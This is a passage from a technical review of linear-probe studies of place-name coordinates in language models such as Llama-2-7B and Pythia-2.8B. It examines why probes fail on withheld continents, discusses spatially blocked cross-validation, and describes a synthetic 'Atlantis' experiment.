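| Word2Vec, averaged over the name | 0.56 / 0.60 | −0.40 / −0.94 |
| GloVe, averaged over the name | 0.48 / 0.55 | −0.52 / −0.89 |

The static Wikipedia vectors for whole articles score −0.03 for latitude and −0.68 for longitude, better than Llama-2-7B on one coordinate and about equal on the other. Barenholtz concludes that none of the representations generalises well.

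The negative scores look worse than having no information at all, but this is partly a result of how R² works. Its zero point is the average of all the places, including those on the missing continent, which the probe never received. If a continent holds a share $p$ of the places, then

$$\bar{y}_{\text{continent}} - \bar{y}_{\text{others}} = \frac{\bar{y}_{\text{continent}} - \bar{y}_{\text{all}}}{1 - p}$$

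The Americas have 9,953 of the 32,603 places, so $p = 0.305$. The American average is therefore 1.44 times as far from the average of the other continents as it is from the overall average, and the corresponding squared error is about twice as large.

A probe that always predicted the average of the four training continents would score a pooled R² of roughly −0.65 for longitude and about −0.3 for latitude. The longitude estimate assumes average longitudes of 20° E for Africa, 85° W for the Americas, 95° E for Asia, 10° E for Europe and 145° E for Oceania, with a standard deviation of 30 degrees within each. The latitude figure comes from a similar calculation.

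Barenholtz doesn't report this comparison, but it changes how his results should be interpreted. For longitude, the probes on both language models do about as well as this uninformed guess. For latitude, Llama-2-7B may do slightly better than the guess, and the Wikipedia vectors clearly do. The scores are still very poor, but they don't show that the probes are systematically misled.

### How the Americas end up in Asia

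The median errors for each continent show where the predictions go wrong:

| Continent withheld | Places | Llama-2-7B, median error in degrees (latitude / longitude) | Pythia-2.8B, median error in degrees (latitude / longitude) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 2,406 | 19.5 / 16.9 | 17.5 / 25.8 |
| Americas | 9,953 | 26.6 / 152.5 | 18.9 / 142.3 |
| Asia | 7,104 | 6.5 / 70.3 | 9.0 / 63.2 |
| Europe | 9,614 | 34.4 / 23.6 | 39.7 / 26.0 |
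| Oceania | 3,526 | 54.4 / 147.8 | 45.4 / 181.0 |
| None (random split) | 32,603 | 3 / 8 | 5 / 13 |

The largest longitude error for Llama-2-7B is 152.5 degrees, for the Americas. If a typical American place is at 85° W, an eastward error of that size puts it at 67.5° E, about the longitude of Karachi.

With the Americas removed, nearly all the training longitudes lie between about 25° W and 180° E. The main exceptions are some Pacific islands. The average training longitude is about 59° E, based on the rough figures above. To predict 85° W, the probe has to extrapolate about 60 degrees west of 25° W, where nearly all its training data ends.

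A simple case shows why this fails. Suppose the activations include an "in the Americas" feature, which is 1 for American places and 0 for all others. A probe fitted to the whole world could start from 59° E and give this feature a weight of −144, so that its prediction for an American place would be

$$59 - 144 = -85$$

Without any American places in the training data, the feature is always 0, and the ridge penalty keeps its weight at 0. The prediction for an American place is then 59° E, which is 144 degrees off and close to Llama-2-7B's actual median error. The remaining difference could come from cues such as English names, which the reduced training data associate partly with Australia and New Zealand.

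If the activations contain a worldwide longitude direction, the probe could in principle use it to extrapolate correctly. The result shows that the fitted probe doesn't use one successfully, but one may still exist. Ridge regression might rely on features that separate Europe from Asia because they vary more strongly than the worldwide direction.

Oceania shows the same problem. A typical place there is at about 145° E, so an error of 147.8 degrees to the west puts it near the Greenwich meridian, which is about the average longitude of the other four continents. Two places on a globe can be at most 180 degrees of longitude apart, but Pythia-2.8B's error is 181 degrees, so Barenholtz evidently measured the errors on a flat scale that doesn't wrap around at the date line.

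Spherical targets would fix the wrapping, but the probe would still have to predict values outside the range of its training data. At 35° N, 85° W, for example, the coordinate $y = \cos\varphi\sin\lambda$ is about −0.82, while almost all places outside the Americas have a $y$ above −0.5.

Extrapolation doesn't explain every failure. Asia has Europe and Africa to its west and Oceania to its east, so a probe with a reliable longitude direction could interpolate. But Llama-2-7B's median longitude error for Asia is 70.3 degrees, nearly nine times its error under the random split. Guessing the average longitude of the other four continents would miss a typical Asian place by about 100 degrees, so some information does carry over, but far less than a map should provide.

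Interpolation works better for dates. When Barenholtz withheld everyone who died between 1600 and 1814, Llama-2-7B's median error was 97 years, about the same as the 101 years for all periods under a random split. Always predicting the average of the other periods would be off by roughly 400 years. The error rose to 509 years for the earliest period and 337 for the latest, where the probe had to extrapolate. Feuerstein and colleagues found a similar contrast in text embeddings of news articles. Their time axes ordered dates well between the examples that defined the axis, but not reliably beyond them.

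### Missing countries have neighbours

In one study, probes do better than chance on unseen countries, while in the other they have a negative R² on unseen continents. The size of the gap in the training data explains much of this difference. When France is missing, the probe is still trained on Belgium, Switzerland, Spain and Italy. If French activations resemble those of neighbouring countries, the probe can put France in western Europe by treating it as a mixture of them. When all of Europe is missing, the probe has none of these neighbours to draw on.

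New York's boroughs support this explanation. There are only five, as with the continents, and most lie along an edge of the city. Withholding Staten Island leaves no training data in the city's southwest corner. The probe loses 72% of its apparent advantage over chance on withheld boroughs, compared with about 20% on withheld countries and states. However, the New York probe is weak even under the random split, so the size of the gap in the training data may not be the only reason.

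The results also look further apart because the two studies use different measures. If a probe put every French town in Switzerland, its errors would be a few hundred kilometres, which would hardly lower a worldwide R² and would give a fairly good proximity error. If it put every American town in Pakistan, R² would fall sharply. Gurnee and Tegmark report neither R² nor errors in kilometres for withheld countries, and Barenholtz doesn't report proximity errors for withheld continents. Gurnee and Tegmark also count each country equally, so Luxembourg matters as much as the United States, while Barenholtz counts each place equally, so the Americas and Europe make up 60% of the score.

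Both sets of results fit a probe that locates an unseen place by its resemblance to nearby places in the training data. That resemblance could come from a hierarchy of regional features, from the mesh of reference points that Gurnee and Tegmark conjecture, or from the geometry that word co-occurrence produces. The results fit poorly with a single pair of latitude and longitude directions that a linear probe can read equally well everywhere.

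### How to divide the map

Researchers who predict soil types or the ranges of species have the same problem with random splits, because nearby sites tend to be alike. They often use spatially blocked cross-validation to address it. They divide the map into blocks, keep each block entirely in the training data or entirely in the test data, and repeat the fit until every block has been in the test data.

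The size of the withheld blocks determines what the score measures. Chu and colleagues, who tested captions for unseen districts, divided each city into a grid and withheld a random 20% of the cells, which were about 0.5 km wide in Los Angeles and 1.2 km wide in London. The probability that all four cells bordering a withheld cell are also withheld is $0.2^4 = 0.16\%$, so nearly every test cell borders a cell assigned to the training data. The test therefore measures how well a model fills small gaps, and gives little evidence of how it would perform if a whole side of the city were missing from the training data.

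Holding out whole countries is a convenient way to test coordinate probes because it removes the country shortcut, but countries vary widely in size. Every place in Luxembourg is within about 50 km of another country, while the centre of Australia is more than 1,000 km from one. Averaging errors across countries therefore mixes easy tests with very hard ones. A buffer of fixed distance around each test place makes the difficulty more even. To test Lyon, for example, a researcher could exclude all training places within 500 km, whichever country they are in, then repeat the test with 1,000 and 2,000 km. Plotting error against buffer distance would connect the results for countries with those for continents.

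Settings tuned during fitting should also be chosen by leaving out whole regions. Barenholtz fixed the layer in advance, but he chose the ridge penalty by leaving out one training place at a time, which favours a penalty that suits countries already in the training data. Leaving out a whole training continent at a time would avoid this, but the published results don't show how much it would improve the scores.

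### An invented region in the Atlantic

*Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (Park, 2026) provides a more controlled test. Park trained small transformers on geometry questions about 5,075 real cities, such as the distance between two cities or whether two line segments cross. Each city had only an arbitrary code, such as "c_1234", so the models could not infer its country or language from its name. The models never received the cities' coordinates, but every answer was calculated from them.

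Park then invented Atlantis, a group of 100 cities in the middle of the Atlantic. He fitted a linear probe to 4,000 real cities and applied it to the invented ones. When Atlantis had been part of the model's training data from the start, the probe located its cities as accurately as other cities. A linear probe can therefore locate cities in a region it was never fitted to, if the model represents that region the same way as the rest of the map.

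This contrasts with the Llama-2 results, but Atlantis is an easier case than the Americas. It lies between the Americas on one side and Europe and Africa on the other, so the probe only had to interpolate. Park's models also learned only from geometry, while Llama-2 learned from text in which nationality and language matter far more than exact position.

In another version, Park introduced Atlantis only after the main training, by fine-tuning the model on two of its seven tasks. The probe still located the new cities fairly well when those tasks were angles and compass directions, but it failed completely when they were distances and perimeters. Errors were nearly ten times as large for pairs of tasks that included distance as for pairs that didn't.

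The model may still have learned something about where Atlantis was, despite the failure. After fine-tuning on distances alone, a model could use the new cities in distance questions but not in the other tasks. Park suggests that training on distances stores the new cities in a part of the activations that the shared map doesn't use. A failed regional holdout in Llama-2 is therefore evidence against one shared linear map, but not against all knowledge of the missing region's location. Park cautions that the results may not apply to large models trained on natural data.

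### Which effects hold on unseen regions

Most of the effects in the earlier sections come from random splits. The two regional-holdout studies of place names cover only a few of the choices:

| Choice | Effect under a random split | Evidence on unseen regions |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | Larger models are more accurate | Little effect for countries and states within Llama-2, and a small gain for boroughs |
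| Model family | Llama-2-7B is well ahead of Pythia-2.8B | Both fail on continents, with a slightly higher R² for Llama-2-7B |
| Layer | Accuracy rises, then levels off around the middle | No comparison of layers |
| Prompt | Questions add little and random tokens do harm | No comparison of prompts |
| Place type | Probes carry over to types they were not fitted to | No separate results by type, and the entity-type holdout doesn't withhold regions |
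| Form of the probe | Neural networks add little for place names | No comparison with linear probes |

The result for size comes from only three models. Godey and colleagues compared many more, but for that comparison they used the same kind of random split as the original study, with 20% of the places set aside. Their finding that accuracy rises with size may therefore partly reflect better recognition of countries the probe saw in training.

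On continents the probe has not seen, Llama-2-7B compares less well with Pythia-2.8B on median error than on R². Its median errors are about 40% lower on both coordinates under the random split, but this advantage nearly disappears when a whole continent is held out. Each model then has the lower median error in five of the ten combinations of continent and coordinate.
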